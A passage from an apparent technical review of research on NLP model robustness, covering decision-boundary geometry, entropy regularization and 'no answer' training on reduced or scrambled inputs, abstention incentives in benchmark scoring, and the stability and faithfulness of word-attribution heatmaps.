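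When a straight line can separate two groups of points, a support vector machine, a standard method from before deep learning, draws a smooth line between them. With 128 examples in the prompt, language models from 1.3 billion to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o, instead produced ragged borders and isolated patches of one label inside the other's region. Accuracy did not reliably reveal this irregularity. On a test set of 100 points, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved with more examples about as fast as that of the conventional methods, while the plots for Llama-2-7B remained fragmented with as many as 256 examples.

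Several changes that should not matter moved the boundary. Shuffling the same 32 examples gave Llama-3-8B a visibly different plot each time. Swapping the invented label names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped predictions, so the names themselves influenced the predictions. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights at 4-bit instead of 8-bit precision changed the answers mainly where the two labels had been about equally probable. Most of the open models' plots came from 8-bit versions, so some of their raggedness could come from rounding.

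Zhao and colleagues also tried to smooth the boundary. Further training on the 128 examples from the prompt didn't help. Training on 1,000 other classification tasks of the same kind did, but adjusting only the last layer gave less smooth plots than adjusting the embeddings or the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Choosing new examples for the prompt at points where the model's predictions were uncertain also helped.

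The effect of the embeddings suggests a partial explanation that Zhao and colleagues did not test separately. They gave the models the coordinates as written numbers, and numbers such as 39 and 40 are close in value but share no digits. A model that processes numbers as strings of tokens could easily treat them differently. If this is the main cause, the plots show more about how language models handle numbers than about their boundaries between ordinary sentences. The models are also from 2023 and 2024, so the plots don't show how current ones behave.

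Zhao and colleagues also tested real text by projecting sentences onto a plane, and again found boundaries that weren't smooth. This is weaker evidence than the grid. A projection can place very different sentences at the same point, so a ragged boundary may come from the projection rather than the model.

### Distance and curvature in a continuous space

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measures the boundary directly in pixel space, which avoids projections. It uses 100 small photographs and two image classifiers.

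1. For each photograph, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label.
2. They searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the one before, then for one at right angles to both, and continued for up to 50 directions.
3. They picked random mixtures of these directions and found the boundary along each by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval between a picture with the original label and one with a different label.
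4. At points on the boundary, they calculated how strongly it bends in each direction.

The boundary was close to the photograph in many directions, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the photograph and flattened it, and affected its shape much more than the network's design did.

Little of this procedure carries over to text, though binary search does in a limited form. If two texts with different labels differ in 16 words, swapping those words one at a time in a fixed order gives a row of 17 texts. Four queries are then enough to find two neighbours with different labels. A different order may lead to a different pair. Right angles have no counterpart in edit counts, because a count of changed words has no direction. Curvature describes how a surface turns over tiny distances, and no text is a tiny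 distance from another. One can compute all these quantities in embedding space, as Bouri and colleagues do with slopes and curvature, but the results describe a space in which almost no point is a text.

Studies of text sometimes rely on geometric findings from research on images. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from earlier findings that adversarial examples lie close to strongly curved parts of the decision boundary. They reason that the network's internal vector for such a text should also be unstable, and they build a detector on that idea. The detector masks up to 20 words, one at a time, and measures how far the text's vector turns each time.

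When the program used gradients to choose which words to mask, the vectors of adversarial texts turned about 1.9 times as much as those of ordinary texts, averaged over three datasets, three attacks and two models. The detector's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%, depending on the combination. When the words were chosen at random, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.88. Tuck and Verma conclude that the whole text is unstable, not just the words that look important. The comparison is less clear for short texts, because 20 random words from a news item of about 40 will include roughly half of the altered ones.

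The experiment is only indirect evidence about the boundary, because Tuck and Verma did not measure any text's distance from it. The attacks they used also leave odd wording, which alone could make a vector less stable. Their data excluded altered texts that failed to flip the label. Those texts would have helped to separate the effect of odd wording from that of being near the boundary, since they contain the same kind of wording but remain on the original side.

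## Training models to be uncertain on meaningless inputs

Training only on proper texts with known labels doesn't penalize a model for being confident about a fragment such as "did". Researchers have tried to add this penalty by including meaningless inputs in the training data and training the model to either produce a high-entropy output or assign an extra label such as "invalid". Both methods greatly change how a model responds to such inputs. It is harder to establish whether they also change how the model processes ordinary sentences.

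### Rewarding entropy on reduced inputs

Feng and colleagues took their trained models and fine-tuned them, meaning that they continued the training with a new objective. They maximized

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary texts x with correct labels y, as in normal training. The second runs over reduced inputs x̃, and H is the entropy of the model's output. The constant λ weights the second sum.

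1. They ran input reduction with beam search on every training example.
2. They collected the shortest versions of each example into one set.
3. They updated the model on two batches of ordinary examples, raising the probability of the correct labels.
4. They updated it on two random batches from the reduced set, raising the entropy of its outputs, and then returned to step 3.

Without step 3, the model could maximize entropy by assigning equal probability to all labels for every text.

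Feng and colleagues chose a λ of 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. These small values leave the steps for the entropy term almost the same size, because each of the two sums had its own Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, and multiplying the entropy term by 0.001 shrinks the gradient and the divisor alike. The learning rate and the number of batches probably affected the balance between the two sums more than λ did.

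### How strongly the entropy term acts

The entropy term works through the scores z that the model gives to the labels. Raising the score of label k changes every probability, at the rate

∂pᵢ/∂zₖ = pᵢ(δᵢₖ − pₖ)

where δᵢₖ is 1 if i and k are the same label and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

∂H/∂zₖ = −Σᵢ (ln pᵢ + 1) pᵢ (δᵢₖ − pₖ) = −pₖ(ln pₖ + 1) + pₖ(1 − H) = −pₖ(ln pₖ + H)

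Training moves each score in this direction. The top label's score goes down because −ln pₖ is smaller than H for a label more probable than the rest.

There is another way to reward uncertainty, which is to treat "all labels equally likely" as the correct answer and minimize the cross-entropy to it. With K labels, this loss is

U = −(1/K) Σ ln pᵢ

and minimizing it moves score k by 1/K − pₖ. The table compares the downward push on the top score for three labels, when the other two share the remaining probability equally.

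| Top probability | Push from entropy | Push from cross-entropy to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.67 |
| 0.977 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.900 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 0.706 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

Pure entropy therefore acts weakly where the model is most confident. In this case its push equals p(1 − p) times the top score's lead, and as p approaches 1, the factor 1 − p shrinks much faster than the lead grows. One step of size 1 on the scores lowers a confidence of 0.977 to 0.973 with the entropy term and to 0.942 with the cross-entropy term. A larger λ doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the push on every example by the same factor, so the moderately confident fragments still dominate a mixed batch.

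The entropy and cross-entropy terms correspond to the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on their order. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) sets out this relationship. The entropy term measures the divergence from the model's output to the uniform distribution, which is at most ln K for K labels. The cross-entropy term measures the divergence from the uniform distribution to the output, which grows without limit as any label's probability approaches zero.

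Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained models on an additional dataset of outliers, inputs unlike those the model is meant to handle. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the objective as the ordinary loss plus λ times an outlier loss. For classifiers, the outlier loss is a cross-entropy that pushes the output towards equal probabilities. The outliers come from existing datasets, so they can be much further from the task than a question with a few words missing. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the training also helped models detect kinds of outliers that were not in the training data.

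The weak gradient seems to matter less in practice than the table suggests. *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction* (Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) applied both terms to reduced inputs in fact verification, where a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. It shortened only the claims. Reduced claims averaged 6.2, 6.8 and 4.2 tokens on three datasets after training with the entropy term, and 6.1, 6.5 and 3.9 after training with cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. If the weak gradient had been a serious problem, the entropy term should have left shorter claims. One possible reason it didn't is that the term was part of the main training, so it could act before the model's confidence on fragments became extreme.

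### Similar methods with other targets

Several better-known techniques also lower confidence or train on altered inputs.

| Method | Inputs it uses | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy regularization on reduced inputs | fragments left by input reduction | high entropy |
| Outlier exposure | texts or images from other datasets | equal probabilities |
| Confidence penalty | ordinary examples | correct label, with some entropy |
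| Label smoothing | ordinary examples | mostly the correct label, with a small share for every label |
| Temperature scaling | held-out ordinary examples, after training | confidence that matches accuracy |
| Adversarial training | inputs built to make the model err | correct label |

The confidence penalty is the most closely related method, since it adds the same entropy term to the objective. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) found in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* that the penalty improved models on six benchmarks in image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. But they computed the entropy on ordinary examples, so their results cover accuracy on proper inputs and don't show how the models would respond to fragments.

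Entropy regularization trains a model to be uncertain when the input no longer contains evidence for an answer. Adversarial training has nearly the opposite purpose, which is to keep the model's answer the same after a harmless edit that would otherwise have changed it. Temperature scaling does neither, because it applies the same scaling factor to full sentences and fragments.

### Results on reduced inputs

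Feng and colleagues repeated input reduction and both human tests after fine-tuning. The table gives the results before and after. Human accuracy is F1 for SQuAD and a percentage elsewhere. The last column is the percentage of choices in which workers preferred the reduced input to a random fragment of equal length.

| Task | Model accuracy | Reduced length in words | Human accuracy on reduced inputs | Preferred to random deletion |
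|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.70 → 62.75 |
| SNLI, all classes | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | – | – |
| SNLI, entailment | – | – | 27.66 → 32.37 | 42.31 → 50.62 |
| SNLI, neutral | – | – | 52.66 → 50.50 | 50.64 → 58.94 |
| SNLI, contradiction | – | – | 60.60 → 63.90 | 49.87 → 56.92 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

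Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly moved. The reduced inputs became longer on every task, with by far the largest change on SQuAD.

After fine-tuning, human accuracy on reduced questions rose, closing about 41% of the gap with full questions on SQuAD and about 32% on VQA. The improvement on SNLI is doubtful. The three class accuracies sum to 147% after fine-tuning, compared with 141% before and 208% for the full hypotheses, so workers recovered less than a tenth of the accuracy they had lost. Accuracy on the neutral class fell. If each figure comes from about 200 answers, as in the first round, none of the three SNLI changes is clearly larger than chance variation.

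Fine-tuning greatly improved some fragments. One SQuAD question is "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?", and its paragraph names two teams that the Broncos beat in different rounds. Before fine-tuning, the question shrank to "Who the defeat the", which fits either team. Afterwards, it shrank only to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game". The question about Astor's money had shrunk to "did", with a confidence of 0.91, but after fine-tuning it shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. In the SNLI example about two men, the fragment changed from "dancing" to "two man dancing". The longer fragment includes the words that conflict with the premise about a man and a woman, so the model's confidence of 0.717 in "contradiction" is now reasonable.

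Feng and colleagues also tested whether random fragments would work as well as reduced inputs. They fine-tuned models on inputs cut to the same lengths by deleting words at random. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced inputs, though the paper gives no figures. The control matters because a model could have learned from the random fragments to be uncertain on very short inputs. Apparently it did not learn this well enough to make input reduction stop earlier. A likely reason is that input reduction looks for fragments on which a model stays confident. Most random fragments are not of this kind, so the model may already have been uncertain enough on them that the entropy term had little to correct.

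### Remedies for altered and scrambled text

For fluent questions with a changed meaning, "no answer" is a better target than high entropy. In SQuAD 2.0, this is the correct response when the paragraph cannot answer the question, so Welbl and colleagues added altered questions with that label to BERT's training data. One version used random name swaps. The other used adversarial training in the usual sense, searching for swaps that fooled the current model and updating them as training went on.

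| Training | Questions with a successful name swap | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| With random swaps | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| With searched swaps | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Training with random swaps worked better than training with searched ones, and Welbl and colleagues suggest that searched swaps led the model to overfit to the attack. Both methods also helped against names the model had not seen in training. Attacks using such names succeeded on 51.7% of questions after ordinary training, 20.7% after training with random swaps and 23.8% after training with searched swaps.

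However, the model trained with random swaps lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained 4.7 on unanswerable ones. A model that predicted "no answer" more often would show the same pattern, and fewer name swaps would succeed against it. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles, training with random swaps reduced successful attacks from 37.3% to 20.8%, while F1 rose by half a point on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

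Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting scrambled or otherwise meaningless text. In the simplest, they left the trained RoBERTa unchanged, calibrated its confidence with temperature scaling and rejected any input for which the confidence was below a threshold. In the second, they fine-tuned the model for three more passes through the data, with an entropy term on the meaningless texts, and then applied a threshold. In the third, they trained the model with "invalid" as an additional label.

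| Method | MNLI: accuracy on ordinary texts | MNLI: meaningless texts rejected | Film reviews: accuracy on ordinary texts | Film reviews: meaningless texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 87.3% | – | 94.0% | – |
| Threshold only | 83.4% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Entropy term and threshold | 86.1% | 89.2% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| "Invalid" label | 85.4% | 97.1% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

A threshold alone did badly on both measures, because RoBERTa's confidence on ordinary and meaningless texts overlapped too much. Training on meaningless text improved the results, and the choice between high entropy and an "invalid" label as the target mattered less. The paper prints the entropy term with a plus sign in a loss, which would reward confidence if taken literally, but the training raised uncertainty in the reported results. The training and test texts came from the same nine transformations.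 Gupta and colleagues also trained the "invalid" label on one transformation at a time and report that the benefit could carry over to others.

The researchers who had shuffled both sentences of each entailment pair also fine-tuned RoBERTa with an added term that maximized the entropy of its predictions on one shuffled copy of each MNLI example. Before this training, 98.4% of pairs had at least one shuffled version, out of 100, that the model labeled correctly. Afterwards, 32.8% did, while accuracy on unshuffled pairs went from 90.5% to 90.8%. Across seven test sets, the share of pairs with such a version after training was between 32.8% and 33.4%.

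A model that gives every shuffled pair the same label, like the imaginary model that always answered "neutral", scores a constant third. The fine-tuned RoBERTa evidently distinguished shuffled text from normal text and produced nearly the same output for all shuffled pairs, with one label always scoring slightly higher than the others. A classifier that cannot decline to answer could score below a third only by systematically avoiding the correct label, which it would first have to identify. The researchers nevertheless saw room for improvement because the score was not close to zero.

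### Effects on other datasets and on calibration

Longpre and colleagues tested whether penalizing confidence on reduced questions makes a model better at questions in general. They mixed equal numbers of ordinary and reduced questions from the start of fine-tuning, with one optimizer and λ = 0.1. They trained BERT this way on six datasets, then subtracted the F1 scores of models trained without the penalty from the scores of these models. The last column uses SQuAD paragraphs to which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences.

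| Trained on | Change on the same dataset | Change on other datasets, with 95% interval | Change on adversarial SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −0.8 | −1.5 ± 2.3 | +3.1 |
| HotpotQA | +0.6 | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +1.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.9 | −2.9 ± 3.5 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −0.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 | −1.1 |
| SearchQA | −0.5 | −5.9 ± 2.9 | −4.0 |
| Average | −0.2 | −2.7 ± 1.1 | −0.6 |

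The average loss on other datasets is larger than its margin of error, but three of the six intervals include zero. Nearly two thirds of the total loss comes from TriviaQA and SearchQA, whose passages are web snippets. Longpre and colleagues give no intervals for the other two columns, where the average changes are small enough to be noise.

The average change of −0.6 on adversarial SQuAD also combines two effects. Five of the six models were trained on other datasets, so their results reflect the move to SQuAD as well as resistance to misleading sentences. The model trained on SQuAD, which did not have to change datasets, improved by 3.1 points, although one model is weak evidence.

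Kruengkrai and Yamagishi questioned the assumption behind this training, that overconfidence causes the short fragments. If so, reduction should leave longer fragments when a model's confidence is well calibrated. They trained RoBERTa on COVIDFACT (claims about COVID-19), FEVER (claims about Wikipedia articles) and VITAMINC (edited pairs of claims and evidence). The table gives the calibration error in percentage points and then the average number of tokens left after reduction.

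| Training | COVIDFACT | FEVER | VITAMINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.2 / 5.8 | 2.4 / 4.1 | 4.0 / 2.4 |
| Label smoothing on ordinary claims | 9.8 / 5.2 | 1.8 / 3.7 | 1.9 / 2.4 |
| Entropy term on ordinary claims | 7.3 / 4.7 | 1.5 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 2.3 |
| Both terms on ordinary claims | 6.6 / 5.2 | 2.0 / 3.5 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Cross-entropy to uniform on reduced claims | 7.4 / 6.1 | 1.9 / 6.5 | 4.2 / 3.9 |
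| Entropy term on reduced claims | 13.5 / 6.2 | 2.1 / 6.8 | 4.1 / 4.2 |
| Both terms on reduced claims | 10.6 / 7.2 | 2.1 / 7.0 | 4.1 / 4.3 |

All three methods that work on ordinary claims improved calibration on every dataset, but the reduced claims never got longer and mostly got shorter. On FEVER and VITAMINC, even the model with standard training was slightly underconfident when its confidence was above 0.95, as it was for most predictions, and its claims still shrank to a few tokens.

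Gupta and colleagues tested label smoothing, temperature scaling and a third method that stops rewarding confidence on examples the model already gets right. All three lowered RoBERTa's calibration error on MNLI, from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09. But the model still gave texts with reordered words the same label as the originals 80% to 82% of the time. Temperature scaling couldn't have changed this, because it adjusts the model's confidence without changing which label it picks. For the other two methods, the paper reports only the labels on the meaningless texts, so confidence on them may still have fallen.

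These results are evidence against general overconfidence, meaning confidence that exceeds accuracy on ordinary texts. They are compatible with Feng and colleagues' more specific explanation that training never taught the model what to do with fragments. The lower half of the table supports this explanation, since claims stayed longer when the training included fragments.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi report that calibration is worse in eight of nine comparisons when a method is applied to reduced claims instead of ordinary ones. Compared with plain training, though, the methods on reduced claims are better calibrated on COVIDFACT and FEVER and only 0.1 to 0.2 points worse on VITAMINC. Adding the entropy term for reduced claims to a plain model therefore does almost no harm to calibration, but it gives up the improvement that the same term would have brought on ordinary claims. Temperature scaling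 recovered a little of that improvement, lowering calibration error on COVIDFACT from 13.5 to 12.4.

Kruengkrai and Yamagishi suspect that the fragments contain valid statistical patterns, in which case high entropy would be the wrong target. They trained new models on reduced claims with the correct labels and tested them on other reduced claims. Accuracy was 81.4%, 94.1% and 90.7% on the three datasets, compared with 74.8%, 79.4% and 72.2% for random fragments of the same lengths. This evidence has the same weakness as the transfer of reduced questions between BERT models. The new models had the same design as the original and may have learned to reproduce its predictions, which were usually correct.

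### Longer fragments and better reading

A model could produce longer fragments without processing sentences any better. Suppose a trained classifier has a filter in front of it that passes ordinary sentences on unchanged but returns nearly equal probabilities for anything that looks like a fragment. Input reduction would then stop earlier, because the original label would lose its lead once the filter took effect. Accuracy on ordinary texts would stay the same, and people would do better on the remaining fragments because they have more words. Yet the classifier would use the same evidence as before to label full sentences. Fine-tuning may have built such a filter into the network, and RoBERTa's constant output on shuffled pairs looks very much like the output of one.

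Higher human accuracy on reduced inputs doesn't show that they kept better words, because they may only be longer. When Longpre and colleagues applied their penalty on SQuAD, human F1 on BERT's reduced questions rose from 41.6 to 60.7, but they note that the extra length may be enough to explain the rise. Feng and colleagues used a better test, asking workers whether they preferred the reduced inputs or random fragments of the same length. On SQuAD the preference for reduced inputs rose by nine points, which suggests that they kept better words as well as more of them. On VQA it hardly changed, so extra length could account for the whole rise in human accuracy there. Even the SQuAD result isn't conclusive, because workers have more to compare when both fragments are longer.

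Kruengkrai and Yamagishi used a more direct check. The refuted claims in COVIDFACT are copies of true ones with one important word replaced, such as "lower risk" changed to "higher risk" in a claim about immunosuppression. A model that classifies such a claim for the right reason relies on this word, so the reduced claim should still contain it. They counted how often it did among the claims the model classified correctly.

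| Training | Tokens left | Important word kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.8 | 49.5% |
| Entropy term on ordinary claims | 4.7 | 38.0% |
| Cross-entropy to uniform on reduced claims | 6.1 | 44.7% |
| Entropy term on reduced claims | 6.2 | 60.1% |
| Both terms on reduced claims | 7.2 | 36.5% |

Training with the entropy term on reduced claims kept the important word most often, ten points more than plain training, with reduced claims less than half a token longer. But the training that left the longest claims kept the important word least often. Those claims averaged 7.2 tokens, compared with about 20 in the full claims. A random selection of that size would keep any particular token about 36% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate, so the extra length seems to come only from stopping the reduction earlier. This calculation is approximate because it treats the important word as one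 token and ignores differences between supported and refuted claims, but it shows that length is not a reliable sign of better reading.

The strongest evidence of a real change comes from Welbl and colleagues, who trained BERT on paragraphs containing only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single date for a "when" question, and tested it on ordinary questions about paragraphs containing several. A model can answer the training questions by picking the only date and ignoring the rest of the question. Adding altered questions labeled "no answer" to the training data raised F1 from 63.1 to 66.6 for questions whose answer is a person, from 58.2 to 65.6 for dates and from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers. The model cannot have improved by predicting "no answer" more often, because every test question has an answer, so the training must have led it to use more of the question.

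The same method raised F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on Jia and Liang's paragraphs with the most damaging added sentences, but the gains are partial. BERT scored between 78 and 82 on the three question types when its training paragraphs didn't have the one-candidate bias. Welbl and colleagues used fluent questions with a changed name, which teach a model that the name matters. With a shuffled sentence or a two-word fragment, a model can succeed more easily by learning to recognize the damage.

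### Training language models to abstain

Developers train models that write their answers to abstain from a bad question, either by declining to answer or by pointing out what is missing. High entropy over the next token would not help the user, because equal probabilities for every token would produce random text. Training a model to abstain is closer to using the "no answer" and "invalid" labels than to entropy regularization.

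After such training, a model can still detect a problem without acting on it, as happened with the Qwen3 model that Gu and colleagues trained. Training in step-by-step reasoning can even reduce abstention, as it did for two models in *AbstentionBench*.

Researchers argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering is never worse, even at p = 0.05. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 four-option questions. If one abstains on the other 30 and the second guesses, they score 70 and about 77.5, so the second ranks higher without being able to reliably answer any more questions. Developers who select or train models by such scores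 will favour the one that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If an error costs c points, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% sure. Under the one-point penalty, the model that guesses gets 77.5 − 22.5 = 55 points and the one that abstains gets 70. The test has to state the penalty in advance, because the right threshold depends on it. This solution also requires the model's confidence to be reasonably well calibrated.

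SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for "no answer" only when the paragraph lacks the answer. If the answer is there but the model can't find it, declining to answer scores no better than a wrong guess. Gupta and colleagues' threshold had the same disadvantage, since every ordinary text it rejected counted as an error.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have a program reject answers below a confidence threshold. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in a news-topic task was often lower on manipulated inputs than on clean ones, but a threshold calibrated on clean inputs still missed many of the manipulated ones.

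## What adversarial inputs reveal about word-importance explanations

An attribution scores each word in a text by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. Programs often display the scores as a heatmap, with darker shading for higher scores, so a developer can check whether the model called a film review positive because of "wonderful" or because of the director's name. Adversarial inputs test these explanations as well as the predictions, because the scores come from the same measurements that attackers use to choose their edits, usually the drop in confidence after deleting a word or the gradient with respect to its embedding.

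An attribution is stable if a small edit that doesn't change the prediction also leaves the scores roughly unchanged. It is plausible if people find the highlighted words convincing as reasons, and faithful if the scores reflect how the model reached its output. An attribution can have one of these properties without the others. A program that always highlights adjectives would be stable, and plausible for most film reviews, but it isn't faithful to any model because its highlights don't depend on one. Highlighting "nobody" in an entailment hypothesis looks odd to a reader, but it is faithful if the model has learned to link that word with contradiction, as the universal triggers suggest some models had. People can judge plausibility by looking at the heatmap, but faithfulness is harder to test because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare the scores with.

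### A heatmap that shifts under small deletions

When Feng and colleagues ran input reduction, they found that heatmaps can be unstable. One SQuAD paragraph is about a contest, sponsored by QuickBooks, in which Death Wish Coffee won a free television commercial. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After the program deleted "contest", "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score in the question. The program then deleted "QuickBooks", which had the lowest score. "Advertisement" fell from the highest score to the lowest, so the program deleted it next, and the model's answer stayed the same.

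Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, which is how much the explanation changes after a small edit. First-order sensitivity is how much the prediction changes. Image researchers had already produced similar shifts by searching for changes to a picture that altered the explanation but not the label. In the QuickBooks example, the shift appeared without such a search, after the program deleted the word that seemed to matter least.

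A small function shows how this can happen. Suppose a sentiment model reads "A wonderful, moving film" and either adjective is enough to convince it. Let a, b and c be 1 if "wonderful", "moving" and "film" are present and 0 if they are not, and let the confidence in "positive" be

f = 0.50 + 0.40 (a + b − ab) + 0.05c

The model's confidence on the full text is 0.95. Deleting either "wonderful" or "moving" alone leaves it at 0.95, because the remaining word has the same effect.

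| Word | Score in the full text | Score after deleting "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0 | – |
| moving | 0 | 0.40 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the full text, "film" looks like the most important word and the two adjectives look useless. Deleting "wonderful" leaves the confidence unchanged, but "moving" then has eight times the score of "film". The gradient gives the same misleading scores for the full text, because ∂f/∂a = 0.40 (1 − b) is zero when "moving" is present.

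The change in one word's score after the deletion of another is their interaction:

I = [f(1,1) − f(1,0)] − [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]

The first number in each bracket is a, the second is b, and c stays at 1. Here I is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40, which is also the second derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b. The leave-one-out score of "wonderful" is f(1,1) − f(0,1), which can be zero whatever the interaction is. Deleting a word with a low score can therefore still change the heatmap.

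An interaction with the opposite sign would produce the shift in the QuickBooks question. Suppose that "QuickBooks" lowers the model's confidence in the coffee company, but only if "advertisement" is missing. Deleting "QuickBooks" would then leave the confidence unchanged but remove the only reason "advertisement" mattered. Feng and colleagues did not test for this mechanism. Their general explanation is that a heatmap presents a prediction as a weighted sum of words, which can mislead if the model combines words non-linearly.

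An unstable heatmap can still be correct. In the toy model, each leave-one-out score correctly gives the effect of deleting only that word. But it is a mistake to read the scores as shares of the credit for the prediction, because a single row of them cannot show that either of two words can compensate for the deletion of the other.

### Deletion and unfamiliar text

Leave-one-out scores have another weakness, which would remain even if words never interacted. Deleting "Broncos" from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" leaves "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", which is out of distribution, meaning unlike the questions in the training data. If the model's confidence changes, the cause may be the missing information or the broken grammar.

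In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) consider this objection too weak as it stands. They argue that for a particular trained model, the cause of the change in confidence is clear, because the experimenter replaced some words and the output changed. Asking how the model would have responded if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

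Hase and colleagues also argue from what people expect of an explanation. A user told that a word was "important" expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. Training data should influence such an explanation, but the random numbers that set the network's starting weights should not. Training data provides little guidance on unfamiliar inputs, so the starting weights and other design choices have more influence on the output. The explanation then conveys something other than what users think it does. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term from earlier work.

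Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, the program replaces it with a mask token and measures the drop in confidence. The mask token never occurs in the training data, so what the model learned about sentiment doesn't determine its output for that token. Suppose two training runs both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but the first gives the mask token 0.90 and the second gives it 0.20. The importance of "awful" would be 0.05 in the first run and 0.75 in the second, even if the two models agreed on every word in the dictionary.

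The method of removing a word therefore matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa models trained for entailment and film-review sentiment, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed the same randomly chosen words each time, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method and not from the lost information. Replacing the words with the mask token or hiding them from the attention layers worked best. Setting the embeddings to zero, the kind of deletion that input reduction's gradient estimate approximates, lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did.

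### Training on fragments with their original labels

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on fragments as well as full texts, which they call counterfactual training. Each training batch includes a second copy of every text, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with words removed by up to 22.9 points. The method of removal also hardly mattered any more.

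This seems to contradict entropy regularization, which trains a model to be uncertain about fragments instead of repeating the label. The two approaches are closer than they look. Suppose that a fragment z comes from texts with label y in a proportion q(y | z) of cases. The average training loss on that fragment is

−Σ q(y | z) ln p(y | z)

which is smallest when the model's probabilities p equal the proportions q. If "are" remains equally often from entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, the best output is one third for each label. If "nobody" comes mostly from contradictions, the best output is a confident "contradiction". The model should therefore become uncertain only to the extent that a fragment really lacks information, which avoids the problem of demanding high entropy on fragments that contain useful clues. In practice most longer fragments occur only once, so the model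 has to generalize from similar ones.

Hase and colleagues then tested explanations with two common measures. Sufficiency is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence when only the selected words remain, so a lower value is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the selected words are removed, so a higher value is better. Both are averages over selections ranging from 5% to 50% of the words. The table gives results for BERT, in percentage points, on SNLI and on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

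| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SNLI, local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
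| BoolQ, local search | −1.2 | −3.5 | 72.8 | 47.8 |

LIME is a popular explanation method that removes random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. Random search tries random selections of words and keeps the one that scores best on the evaluation measure. Local search, the paper's own method, starts from ten random selections and keeps any small change that improves the score. All three had the same limit of about 1,000 model runs. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, and only local search consistently beat random search.

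The negative values for SNLI in the first column mean that the ordinary model was, on average, more confident on the selected fragments than on the full texts. Measured by sufficiency, these fragments are excellent explanations. Feng and colleagues would consider the same result a defect, because their program also searches for small fragments on which the model stays confident. A fragment can therefore get a good sufficiency score whether it contains the model's reasons or is meaningless and just happens to trigger the same label.

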